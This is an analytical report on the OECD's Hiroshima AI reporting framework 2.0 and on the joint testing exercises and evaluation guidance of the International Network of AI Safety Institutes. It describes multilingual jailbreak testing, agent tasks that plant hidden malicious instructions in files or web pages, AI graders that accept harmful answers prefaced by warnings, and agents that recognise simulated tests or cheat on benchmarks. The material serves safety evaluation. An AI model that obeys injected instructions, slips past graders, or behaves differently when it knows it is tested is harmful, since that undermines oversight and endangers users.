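Question 1A is mandatory and fills a clear gap in the first version. According to a note, organisations may base thresholds on capabilities, as developers did in their 2024 Seoul commitments, or on the size and reversibility of the harm. They may also explain how their safeguards increase with a model's capability. Question 2A adds the decision process: who can approve deployment, what evidence they need, and what safeguards must be in place.

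A regulator could learn a good deal from these answers about how a developer makes decisions, but not necessarily how strict it is. Suppose two developers both report thresholds for biological weapons. One adds safeguards when its model can give useful help to a novice, the other only when its model can help a trained biologist. Both can tick the same box, so readers would see the difference only if both companies chose to describe it under 1A. Even then, the companies might measure "useful help" differently.

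The OECD had a reasonable case for not asking for risk estimates, because without an agreed method the figures would have looked more comparable than they were. But it could have asked developers to describe how they judge likelihood and severity from test results. Their answers would have shown which methods companies already use, and a custodian would need to know that before writing a common method.

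### Who filed under version 2.0

Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, and the OECD published them on October 2. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round filed again, joined by 15 new ones. Nine of the 31 came from France, which had none in the first round and held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched the new form. Japan had seven, the United States six and Canada four. The participants included large technology firms, the Paris transport operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and Fayston Preparatory School, which had also filed in the first round.

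OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and apparently Google filed reports, but Meta and xAI did not. Coverage of frontier developers was therefore fairly good again, and Cohere was a useful addition.

Pledges did not reliably predict who would file. The Japanese ministry counted 57 organisations that had promised in May to use the new form, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere. Anthropic filed although it was not on the OECD's list. By late November, 31 organisations had filed, but only about 20 of them had pledged to, and Amazon and Mistral AI had not yet filed. Organisations that missed the November count may still file, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. In May it asked for reports by September 1 for its next review, but the November blog post gives January 15, 2027 as the date for inclusion in a forthcoming analytical report.

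Amazon's only report dates from October 31, 2025, so the company has missed its annual renewal. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still lists a missed renewal as a ground for removal. If the OECD does not act, annual reporting will depend on each company's willingness to continue.

### What the reports show about agents

The first detailed results concern agents. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on December 1, 2026, Russo and Choi report that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26, or 77%, have specific practices for identifying the risks, and 16 describe how they include agents in risk management over a system's life. Eight assess the whole system, including the model, the agent's tools, the data and memory it can access, and the other systems it connects to.

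The whole-system figure matters because an agent's risk depends heavily on what it can access. A model that is harmless when it can only draft payments may cause losses if it can also send them, and a test of the model alone would miss that difference. One firm with fewer than ten employees reports checking which tools each AI product can access and what the product could do without human action, so this kind of assessment does not require a large safety team.

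The two figures probably measure different things. The figure of 20 matches a tick-box in question 2, which every organisation saw. There is no equivalent box for assessing the whole system, so the eight are probably the organisations that described this in their own words. Others may do it without mentioning it. The gap between 20 and eight therefore does not show that 12 organisations look only at the model.

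Even so, these counts are an improvement on the first round. The OECD can repeat the questions in 2027 and see whether the shares change, if it keeps the wording and accounts for changes in who files. The total of 20 still combines developers of frontier models with firms that added an agent to a customer service product. The form records each organisation's role, so the OECD could publish separate figures for model developers, which would be much more useful for judging catastrophic risk.

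### The overlap with EU rules

The OECD also presents version 2.0 as a way to connect different sets of rules. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared the framework's questions with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. Ségerie and Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) that 80% of the questions concern requirements the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the rules.

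The share of all questions that align strongly or partly is therefore:

0.80 × 0.58 = 0.464, or about 46%

Another 34% cover the same subjects as EU rules but match them less closely, and the remaining 20% fall outside those rules. No whole number of the 31 main questions comes to 80%, so CeSIA probably counted some of the follow-ups separately. The 46% includes both strong and partial matches, and a partial match may leave a company with a lot of extra work.

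CeSIA started from the OECD's questions and looked for matching EU rules, so its result does not show how much of the EU code the questions cover. If a code had 100 duties and a questionnaire had ten questions that all matched the same five duties, every question would align with the code, but the questionnaire would cover only 5% of it.

This matters particularly for risk estimates, which the EU code requires but the OECD does not ask for. That gap does not lower CeSIA's percentages, because there is no OECD question to count as a mismatch. Finding such gaps would require starting from the EU duties and looking for an OECD question that matches each one.

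The mapping does support Ségerie and Salter's narrower conclusion that a company can reuse much of its evidence for the EU when it files with the OECD. This would also make some of that evidence public, since developers send their EU risk reports to the AI Office. Reusing OECD evidence for the EU does not work as well. The OECD warns on its website that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks.

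### Breadth or depth

The revision clearly made answers easier to tabulate, but critics could argue that it also turned the framework towards small firms and away from catastrophic risk. The OECD itself says in its press release that the changes extend the framework "beyond large model developers". Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, hoped that broader reporting would encourage firms of all sizes and across industries to adopt AI. That is a legitimate aim, but a form that builds trust in everyday business software would not necessarily help a regulator judge whether a new model could assist a biological attack.

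The second half of the charge, that the revision lost depth on catastrophic risk, is harder to sustain because the first version had little. Version 2.0 names weapons, cyber and autonomy thresholds, requires an answer about severe risk, and covers agents in several places. These are small gains. The better criticism is that the OECD put most of its effort into breadth and did not use the new roles to ask frontier developers harder questions.

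Evidence from outside the framework suggests that companies will not supply that depth unless asked. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Almost no company acknowledged dangerous capabilities, which experts had judged among the most severe risks. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not publicly traded, and a company may manage a risk that it does not mention. Still, the pattern is a good reason to ask about each severe risk by name.

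Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies state which risks they face and which safeguards address each one. Version 2.0 covers risks and safeguards in separate sections and does not require organisations to connect them. A developer can tick a box for biological weapons thresholds and list its security measures later in the form without showing which of them would stop someone from using its model to make a weapon.

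There is a case for starting with breadth. Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting with corporate climate reporting, in which companies first published inconsistent accounts, then adopted a common framework, and later faced legal requirements. The shared vocabulary gave regulators something to build on. But the strongest effect they cite came after reporting became compulsory, when British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The OECD framework remains voluntary and unverified. More tick-boxes make companies' claims easier to count, but they also make false claims easier to submit.

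## The joint testing exercises of the AI safety institutes

The Network's members run tests themselves, whereas the OECD collects what developers write about their own. The members carried out three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025 to learn how to test, not to establish whether a particular model was safe. The exercises show that institutes can work out why their scores differ. The institutes did not report testing a leading closed model before its release in any of the exercises, and they did not turn any score into an estimate of risk.

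### A forum with no power over developers

The UK and the US announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023 to give their governments the technical capacity to evaluate advanced models, according to TIME. On November 21, 2024, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations. The US became the first chair, and the members agreed to work on synthetic content, foundation model testing and risk assessment, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

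The Network, which took its present name in December 2025, cannot make a developer hand over a model, publish a score or delay a release. Some members have such powers in their own jurisdictions, as the EU's AI Office does under the AI Act, but they do not exercise them through the Network. Its influence therefore depends on whether members, and the developers they deal with, adopt lessons from the exercises.

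### The pilot: three institutes, one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024, just before the launch. They wanted to see what happens when separate teams give the same model the same public tests. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the three benchmarks the teams used. GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. None of the three measures a dangerous capability. The institutes knew that models already scored close to the maximum on the first two, but accepted this because they were studying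 the testing process.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, final result | SQuAD2.0 set-up | SQuAD2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | Four worked examples, no written reasoning, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | No examples, no written reasoning, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | No examples, written reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 |

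The GSM8K result shows how a small technical choice can change a score. All three teams put eight worked examples before each question and asked the model to write out its reasoning. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but their first scores still differed by 6.5 percentage points.

The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to two settings. The token limit caps how much text the model may write (a token is a word or part of a word), and output parsing is how a program picks the final answer out of that text.

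These settings could cause a model to be marked wrong on a question it can answer. In an invented example, a shop has 60 apples and sells a third of them, and the model is asked how many are left. A model that reasons in writing first works out that the shop sold 20, then subtracts to get 40. If the token limit cuts the text off after the first step, the scoring program may take 20 as the answer. If the model finishes but writes "40 apples" where the program expects only a number, a strict program may also mark it wrong.

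Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the correction. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the change is equivalent to about 83 more correct answers:

0.063 × 1,319 ≈ 83

Correcting the set-up lowered the error rate Singapore measured for the model from 10.1% to 3.8%. The institutes did not publish how much of the drop came from each setting.

The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, with stated margins of 0.6 and 0.5. If those are standard errors, chance could barely explain the gap. Either way, a regulator with a threshold of 95% would have had conflicting results, because the model would have fallen short in the British test and passed in the other two.

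The SQuAD2.0 scores differed for another reason. The teams deliberately wrote different prompts, and the US spent extra time improving its own. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. The gap reflected different amounts of capability elicitation rather than a mistake, and the right amount depends on the question. Estimating what a determined attacker could get out of a model requires a serious effort, but basic instructions may be more informative about ordinary use. The institutes sensibly proposed reporting a range of scores across different set-ups, though a law with a single threshold would still need a rule for choosing among them.

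The US ran MMMLU alone and found that the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the test's worked examples were in English even when the questions were in other languages, so the test may have widened the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, and that institutes should record their methods before testing and agree on how to report negative results.

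### The multilingual exercise: ten languages and an AI grader

Singapore and Japan led the next exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and whether an AI model can grade the answers as reliably as people can. The members published the first results for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

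The exercise covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories: 251 on jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, although they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third model then graded the answers, and people at the participating institutes checked its grades in languages they knew.

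An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. Human graders judged, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and generally strongest on intellectual property. English scored worse than several other languages on privacy.

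Some differences between languages were much larger than the averages showed. French and English were only about one point apart overall, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on a set of questions about private information and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking. In Japan's own tests, jailbreaking attempts against one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. South Korea found 98 jailbreaking prompts that worked against the model only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English.

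### How much an AI grader misses

The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Most often, they disagreed about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. The AI grader detected the warning and accepted the answer.

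These rates understate the problem, because most answers are acceptable, and those are easy to agree on. Japan published enough detail on 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property to show what the grader missed.

| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 | 400 |
| Acceptable to the AI grader | 359 | 389 |
| Acceptable to the human graders | 319 | 370 |
| Unacceptable to the human graders | 81 | 30 |
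| Unacceptable answers the AI grader accepted | 40 | 19 |
| Disagreement, as a share of all answers | 10% | 5% |
| Misses, as a share of unacceptable answers | 49% | 63% |

The AI grader had fewer disagreements with people on Model 2, but it missed almost two thirds of that model's bad answers. Japan's team considered the grader promising as a first screen because it never rejected an answer that people accepted. However, missed bad answers, which were common here, matter more in a safety test than false alarms.

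The true figures may be worse. The human graders in Japan could see which model had written each answer and the AI grader's verdict on it, and this may have made them more likely to agree with the AI grader. Japan's team recommended hiding this information in future.

Human graders also disagreed with one another. Four Korean reviewers differed on several answers, and some changed their minds when they looked again. French and English graders reached opposite conclusions about whether similar answers to the same question gave enough detail to act on. A Canadian grader working in Cantonese found that, under the shared guidelines, an answer could pass if it gave a warning followed by usable detail, and doubted that it should. Elsewhere in the exercise, graders treated much the same pattern as a failure, which is the kind of dispute a custodian would have to settle.

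### When a translated test becomes a different test

Some prompts changed meaning in translation. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word closer to "copy", which sounds much less suspicious. A different prompt requested a poem by T. S. Eliot without permission. The Canadian team judged answers under Canadian law, where the copyright on Eliot's work had expired, so there was no violation to test.

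The models also did not always reply in the language of the question. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. In a Japanese test, 62% of one model's answers were in English. A safety score for Cantonese therefore partly measures the safety of replies in English and Mandarin. The score may reflect what a user would get, but it does not show how the model behaves when it writes Cantonese.

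Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote, and the rest to the graders. This supports the general finding that safeguards vary by language. Translation could still be a cause, because a prompt distorted in translation also changes what the model writes.

Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts independently, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. These runs could have shown how closely two institutes reproduce each other's scores, but Vij and colleagues do not publish a side-by-side comparison. Their main results come from Singapore's single run in each language.

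The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by the UK. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the UK tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. The members published no scores, but they reported spending less time interpreting the results than in the pilot because everyone had agreed on prompts and software beforehand.

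### The agent exercise: fraud and leaks

The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. Members published the results in July 2025 to coincide with a Network meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report.

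For the tests on fraud and leaks, Singapore used a larger closed-weight model and a smaller open-weight one, neither of which the report names. Each received 156 tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools so that a failure could not hurt anyone. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, which it had to ignore. The rest were harmless but vague or risky, and the agent had to finish them safely or ask for clarification.

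The closed model passed 46% of tasks on average, with rates from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The open model averaged 23%, with rates from 14% to 35%. Both did much worse than the models in the multilingual exercise, although the tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison. Overall, pass rates were slightly higher in English, but only because of the closed model.

The pass rate depends on both an agent's safety and its competence. An agent could fail a harmless task because it refused, leaked information or could not operate a tool, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks failed for technical reasons. Poor ability could also make an agent look safer. Canada's team found that both models did better in Farsi than in English when a harmless user gave the instructions, including in tests with a hidden instruction meant to mislead the agent. The team suspected that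 the models were less able to carry out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. France's team was right to conclude that an overall pass rate is extremely hard to interpret.

AI graders again had trouble matching human judgements. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the two models that graded the agents disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. They were usually, but not always, too lenient. In the English tests that Japan analysed, one grader passed a model on 66% of malicious requests, while people passed it on 49%. On leak tasks with hidden instructions, the same grader passed that model on 28%, while people passed it on 84%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so an AI grader could produce a nearly correct overall score while being badly wrong about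 both kinds of task.

The teams calculated some of their figures differently. For the closed model's pass rate in English, Canada gives 57.1%, South Korea 59.5% and France 60%. They may have differed over whether to count tasks that the graders had marked as impossible to assess. Australia's figures for Mandarin imply that the two AI graders disagreed with people on roughly 43% and 55% of all tasks, although the main results give maximums of 36% and 41% for any language. The main results leave out tasks that people could not assess, and Australia's team attributes some of the disagreements to such tasks. A written definition of each rate would probably have removed most of these differences, and would have cost much less than another round of tests.

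Seah and colleagues also report that they ran each model only once per language, so a difference of two percentage points meant about three tasks. Translated tools sometimes broke because a name in the task no longer matched the name in the code. Some agents recognised that the tools were simulated. In English, the graders noticed this at least twice with the closed model and five times with the open one. An agent that knows it is being tested may not behave as it would with real accounts.

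### The agent exercise: hacking tasks and test settings

For cybersecurity, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other open-weight models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on 79 tasks from a second public benchmark, Intercode. In each task, an agent must find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a system or program. The teams gave each model ten attempts per task, then varied one setting at a time to see what changed the success rate.

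In the baseline runs for the prompt tests, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and Model F in 56.5%. On the harder Cybench tasks, they succeeded in only 10.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. Two teams could report "cyber scores" for Model E that were 57 points apart if one used Intercode and the other used Cybench.

| Setting | What the teams changed | What they found |
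|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Token limit | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no additional successes for Model E |
| Attempts | Up to ten per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
| Prompts | Two alternatives | No significant effect overall, but lower average scores on Intercode |
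| Tools | Removal of one of two main tools | Slightly lower scores and much more text, as agents found ways around the loss |

Prompts may still matter, even though the teams found no significant effect from them. In the pilot, different set-ups changed a score by more than nine points. Here the teams tried only two alternative prompts, their margins of uncertainty were wide, and Cybench was so hard for these models that their scores had little room to fall. On Intercode, Model E's score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one of the alternative prompts.

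Repeated attempts matter because the same agent often succeeds once and fails the next time. This happened on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks with Model E and on 45 with Model F. An attacker can usually try again, so the chance of at least one success may be more relevant to risk than the average. If an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is:

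1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

One laboratory could report 20% for this agent and another 89%, even if both agreed on what it did. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider measures of this second kind.

Errors in the test environment lowered some scores too. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed as a direct result. This lowered the model's benchmark score by at most half a percentage point, since there were 790 attempts in all. But the teams' keyword search also found signs of similar faults, such as missing files and failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The tasks were still solvable, so these percentages don't measure how many successes were lost, but they suggest that the scores understate what the models could do, particularly Model F.

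The teams concluded that testers should try out settings on a few tasks before a full evaluation, set the token limit past the point where more text stops helping, and check that every task is solvable. They warn that a more capable model may make better use of a larger limit, so the figure of 2.5 million tokens is not a general recommendation. Their summary also shows why a method needs an editor, because it swaps the results for two models. In the detailed analysis, higher temperature hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F, but the list of lessons has this the wrong way round, and UK AISI repeats the mistake in its own account.

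### No route from score to decision

All the models the members named were already public. The closed model in the agent exercise was anonymous, but Seah and colleagues base their description of its language support on the developer's statements, so it was probably on the market too. They report no special access before release.

The members also did not use the test results to estimate how likely or severe any harm would be. In their February 2025 account, they warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release. Their publications record no case in which a developer or regulator changed a decision because of an exercise. In both larger exercises, the members withheld which model had earned which score, so an outside regulator could not have acted on the results.

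The institutes had good reasons to begin with open models and public benchmarks. They could exchange code and read each other's transcripts, which is how Singapore found its error. The same exchange would be much harder with an unreleased model, because the developer would have to agree, and with tests of biological or cyber weapons, because the transcripts might help an attacker. Individual institutes do test models before release. OpenAI, for instance, named the American and British institutes among its outside assessors in its first HAIP report. But the Network has not shown two institutes testing the same unreleased model separately and then reconciling their results, the way bank supervisors compare different banks' estimates for one portfolio.

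### The missing United States

The US helped lead the pilot, but the reports on the two later exercises do not list it as a participant. Both reports list the same nine participants: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. Japan AISI's notice, *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, refers to ten countries but does not name them.

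The US may be missing from the multilingual exercise's participants simply because it did not grade a language. The Network's February 2025 account credits it with input and analysis on the cybersecurity part, while the later report by Vij and colleagues covers only the language part. That would not explain why the US is also missing from the list of participants in the agent exercise, where the cybersecurity teams used software written by the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The members have not published a reason. The US government reorganised and renamed its institute in June 2025, shortly before the results came out, and this may have disrupted its work, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

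The US did not leave the Network. CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026), its parent standards agency, promised that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. UK AISI (2026) still listed the US among the Network's ten members in July 2026. By November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). Those problems came too late to explain an absence in 2025.

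American participation matters because most leading closed models come from American companies. The US government has meanwhile gone ahead with its own testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise by early December 2026, and its members have since put their shared lessons into written guidance.

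## The institutes' first agreed guidance on evaluation

The Network published its first agreed method in July 2026, 20 months after its launch. The method covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers, and describes the process from choosing a test to checking the results for errors. It does not cover how to judge risk from a score, and it leaves out most of the tests needed to assess catastrophic risk.

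### San Diego and the new name

The network's members began to move from joint tests to written guidance in San Diego in early December 2025, when CAISI hosted them alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They held technical workshops with researchers and companies, and confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became Network Coordinator.

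Members gave different reasons for the change. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes it to changing priorities and the pace of AI development, and presents public trust as vital to adoption. In *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, Yoo (2025) reports that the head of South Korea's institute also cited rapid changes in AI since the Network began, and that the change followed British-led calls to drop the old label. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the aims of US participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

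Neither the British nor the American statement mentions catastrophic risk. Both governments had already removed "safety" from the names of their institutes, so the new title also made the Network's name consistent with theirs. The title is reasonably accurate, since the joint exercises were about how to measure.

### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus:

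1. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it.
2. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. They should fit the set-up to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
4. They should check quality even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts.
5. They should describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's capabilities.
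6. They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
7. They should estimate uncertainty and design tests that reflect real conditions.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures.

Some of these points, particularly those on transcripts and languages, clearly reflect the joint exercises. The fifth would stop an evaluator from reporting an easy hacking test and a hard one as a single "cyber score". But the list sets no minimums, so a laboratory that tried a single prompt and one that spent a month improving its prompts would both comply if they reported what they had done.

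The members also listed five open questions, the first of which was whether evaluations should use risk models. Supporters thought that a risk model ties a test to a concrete scenario, so that evaluators do not measure abstract abilities without a purpose. Others pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, as when someone runs a public benchmark to see how well an AI model performs. This is a good reason not to require a risk model for every test, but it does not justify omitting one when an evaluator wants to draw conclusions about risk. The EU, which is a member, already requires signatories of its Code of Practice to carry out risk modelling.

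The other questions were what to prioritise on a limited budget, what information to share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that three institutes had published by July. France's institute recommends first working out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive material such as weapons-related test data and methods of defeating safeguards. Singapore's begins testing a system by identifying the relevant risks.

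Each of these papers is the work of a single institute, not a position shared by all ten members. UK AISI lists no paper on risk models or report templates. But the French and Singaporean advice comes close to addressing risk models, because an evaluator can hardly identify relevant risks, or choose a result that would change a decision, without some idea of how the harm would happen.

### From an objective to a test

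The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released their guidance at a meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a 20-page document for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not build. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes its readers as those who assess models for governments and businesses.

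Suppose a government hires a testing firm to find out whether a new model knows more about breaking into computer networks than its predecessor. The firm first records its objective, which is to compare the two models. It then defines what it will measure (the "measurement construct"), which might be the ability to answer expert questions about network intrusion. The firm should note that this construct excludes the ability to carry out an intrusion.

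Next, the firm surveys existing benchmarks. It should avoid saturated ones, on which the best models all score too highly to be told apart. Two of the three benchmarks in the Network's own pilot were saturated. The firm should read some of the questions, consider whether the models were trained on them, and look for a human score to compare with. It should also record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly or only something related to it. If the link is indirect, the members advise supporting it with threat models, use cases and expert knowledge. This is the closest the members come in their guidance to asking for a risk model.

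The firm must also decide whether to automate the grading. The members warn that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score rather than what they want to know. They advise evaluators who use an AI grader to compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. They do not specify how large the sample should be or how much agreement is enough, although the AI grader in their multilingual exercise had accepted about half or more of the bad answers in Japanese. Two firms could therefore both follow this advice and end up with graders of very different quality.

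To keep results comparable, the Network says evaluators should always mark answers in the same way. They may give each model different prompts if they want to know the best it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. This is a sensible response to the pilot's conflicting reading scores. It also means two scores may still differ because one team tried harder, and a reader would have to study the documentation to find out.

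Much of the advice on elicitation is to record the randomness of the output, how much reasoning the model does before it answers, which company's servers run it, whether its safeguards are on, and how many attempts it gets. Evaluators should also state how they combine repeated attempts into one score. The members do not prescribe values for any of these settings.

### How to divide 200 test items

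The Network's most specific advice is to divide the test items into three sets that do not overlap. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts on one set of questions will probably find some that suit those questions by luck, and the final score on the same questions will then be too high. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Evaluators experiment by hand on the exploratory set, which has about two to five items. They use the tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, to choose prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which evaluators should not look at until they have finished tuning. If the firm's benchmark has 200 items, it might use 5 for exploring, 150 for tuning and 45 for the reported score.

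The disadvantage is a much less precise score. For a model that answers half the items correctly, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of items)

| Items behind the score | Margin | Interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | ± 15 percentage points | 35% to 65% |
| 200 | ± 7 percentage points | 43% to 57% |

The firm wants to compare two models, which adds uncertainty. If it treats the two scores as independent, they would have to differ by about 21 points on 45 items, or about 10 points on all 200, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap needed is usually smaller because both models answer the same questions, but the firm could still miss a modest improvement in the new model.

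Better statistics help somewhat. NIST tested a more elaborate method on results from 22 frontier models and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But no method can recover the information in the 155 items the firm did not use for its score. The firm could instead tune its prompts on a similar benchmark and keep all 200 items for the final test, although the prompts might suit the final test less well.

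The members call their percentages a rule of thumb and explain in a footnote that the number of items in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more than their share of the total. With 2,000 items, for instance, the firm could still explore on 5 and tune on 150. Scoring on the other 1,845 would give a margin of error of about 2 points, compared with about 4 if it kept only a quarter of the items for the score. The shares therefore work worst for small benchmarks, where evaluators most need guidance.

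### Running the test and looking for faults

The firm then writes the code in separate, replaceable parts and numbers each version. The members recommend existing software, such as Inspect from the British institute or Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, because it handles errors and records results in a standard way. The firm should begin with small runs and move to the full test only once these work.

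Under the guidance, an evaluator should keep complete logs of what the model received and wrote, and of how any AI grader judged the answers. The evaluator should also record the exact model, the company serving it, the code version and all the settings, and label each log as a trial or final run. This is some of the most useful advice in the document, since the institutes could find the cause of their conflicting maths scores in the pilot only because they had logs to exchange.

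Evaluators should keep debugging throughout, report margins of uncertainty, and read transcripts, especially of failures. They should look for models that cheat, for example by finding the answers online, and for signs that a model has recognised the test. A model may recognise the test without mentioning it, and the members acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure this yet.

One piece of debugging advice doesn't fit well with the item split. A model may perform badly because of a fault in the way a company runs it, so the members suggest using the exploratory set to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores. But that set may have only five items. Suppose the developer reports 80% and a fault has reduced the model's true rate to 60%. The model would still get at least four of five items right about a third of the time:

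5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34

The tuning set would be a much better place for this check.

The guidance is also inconsistent about preregistration, in which researchers fix their approach and objectives before they collect data. The glossary describes it as best practice and sets out a full procedure for reviewing and approving plans in advance, but in the steps themselves, evaluators settle only the objective and the construct beforehand.

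### The American draft behind the guidance

Much of the structure of the Network's guidance comes from NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices that CAISI wrote for technical staff who evaluate models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance follows the first two in almost the same order but has no equivalent of the third. Its main text refers to AI 800-2 ten times.

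The difference is therefore clearest in the reporting of results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by AI researchers, goes through the American draft practice by practice. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) summarises the draft's advice on claims.

| Question | NIST AI 800-2 draft | The Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|
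| How uncertain is the score? | A separate practice on statistical analysis, which distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of items | A single point under debugging: report standard errors or intervals |
| What should evaluators share? | Evaluation details, with item-by-item results and transcripts as options to consider | Keep full logs and report certain settings; no advice on publishing the logs |
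| What may they conclude? | Make qualified claims and do not generalise beyond the test's scope | Define the construct clearly to limit the claims; interpretation is out of scope |

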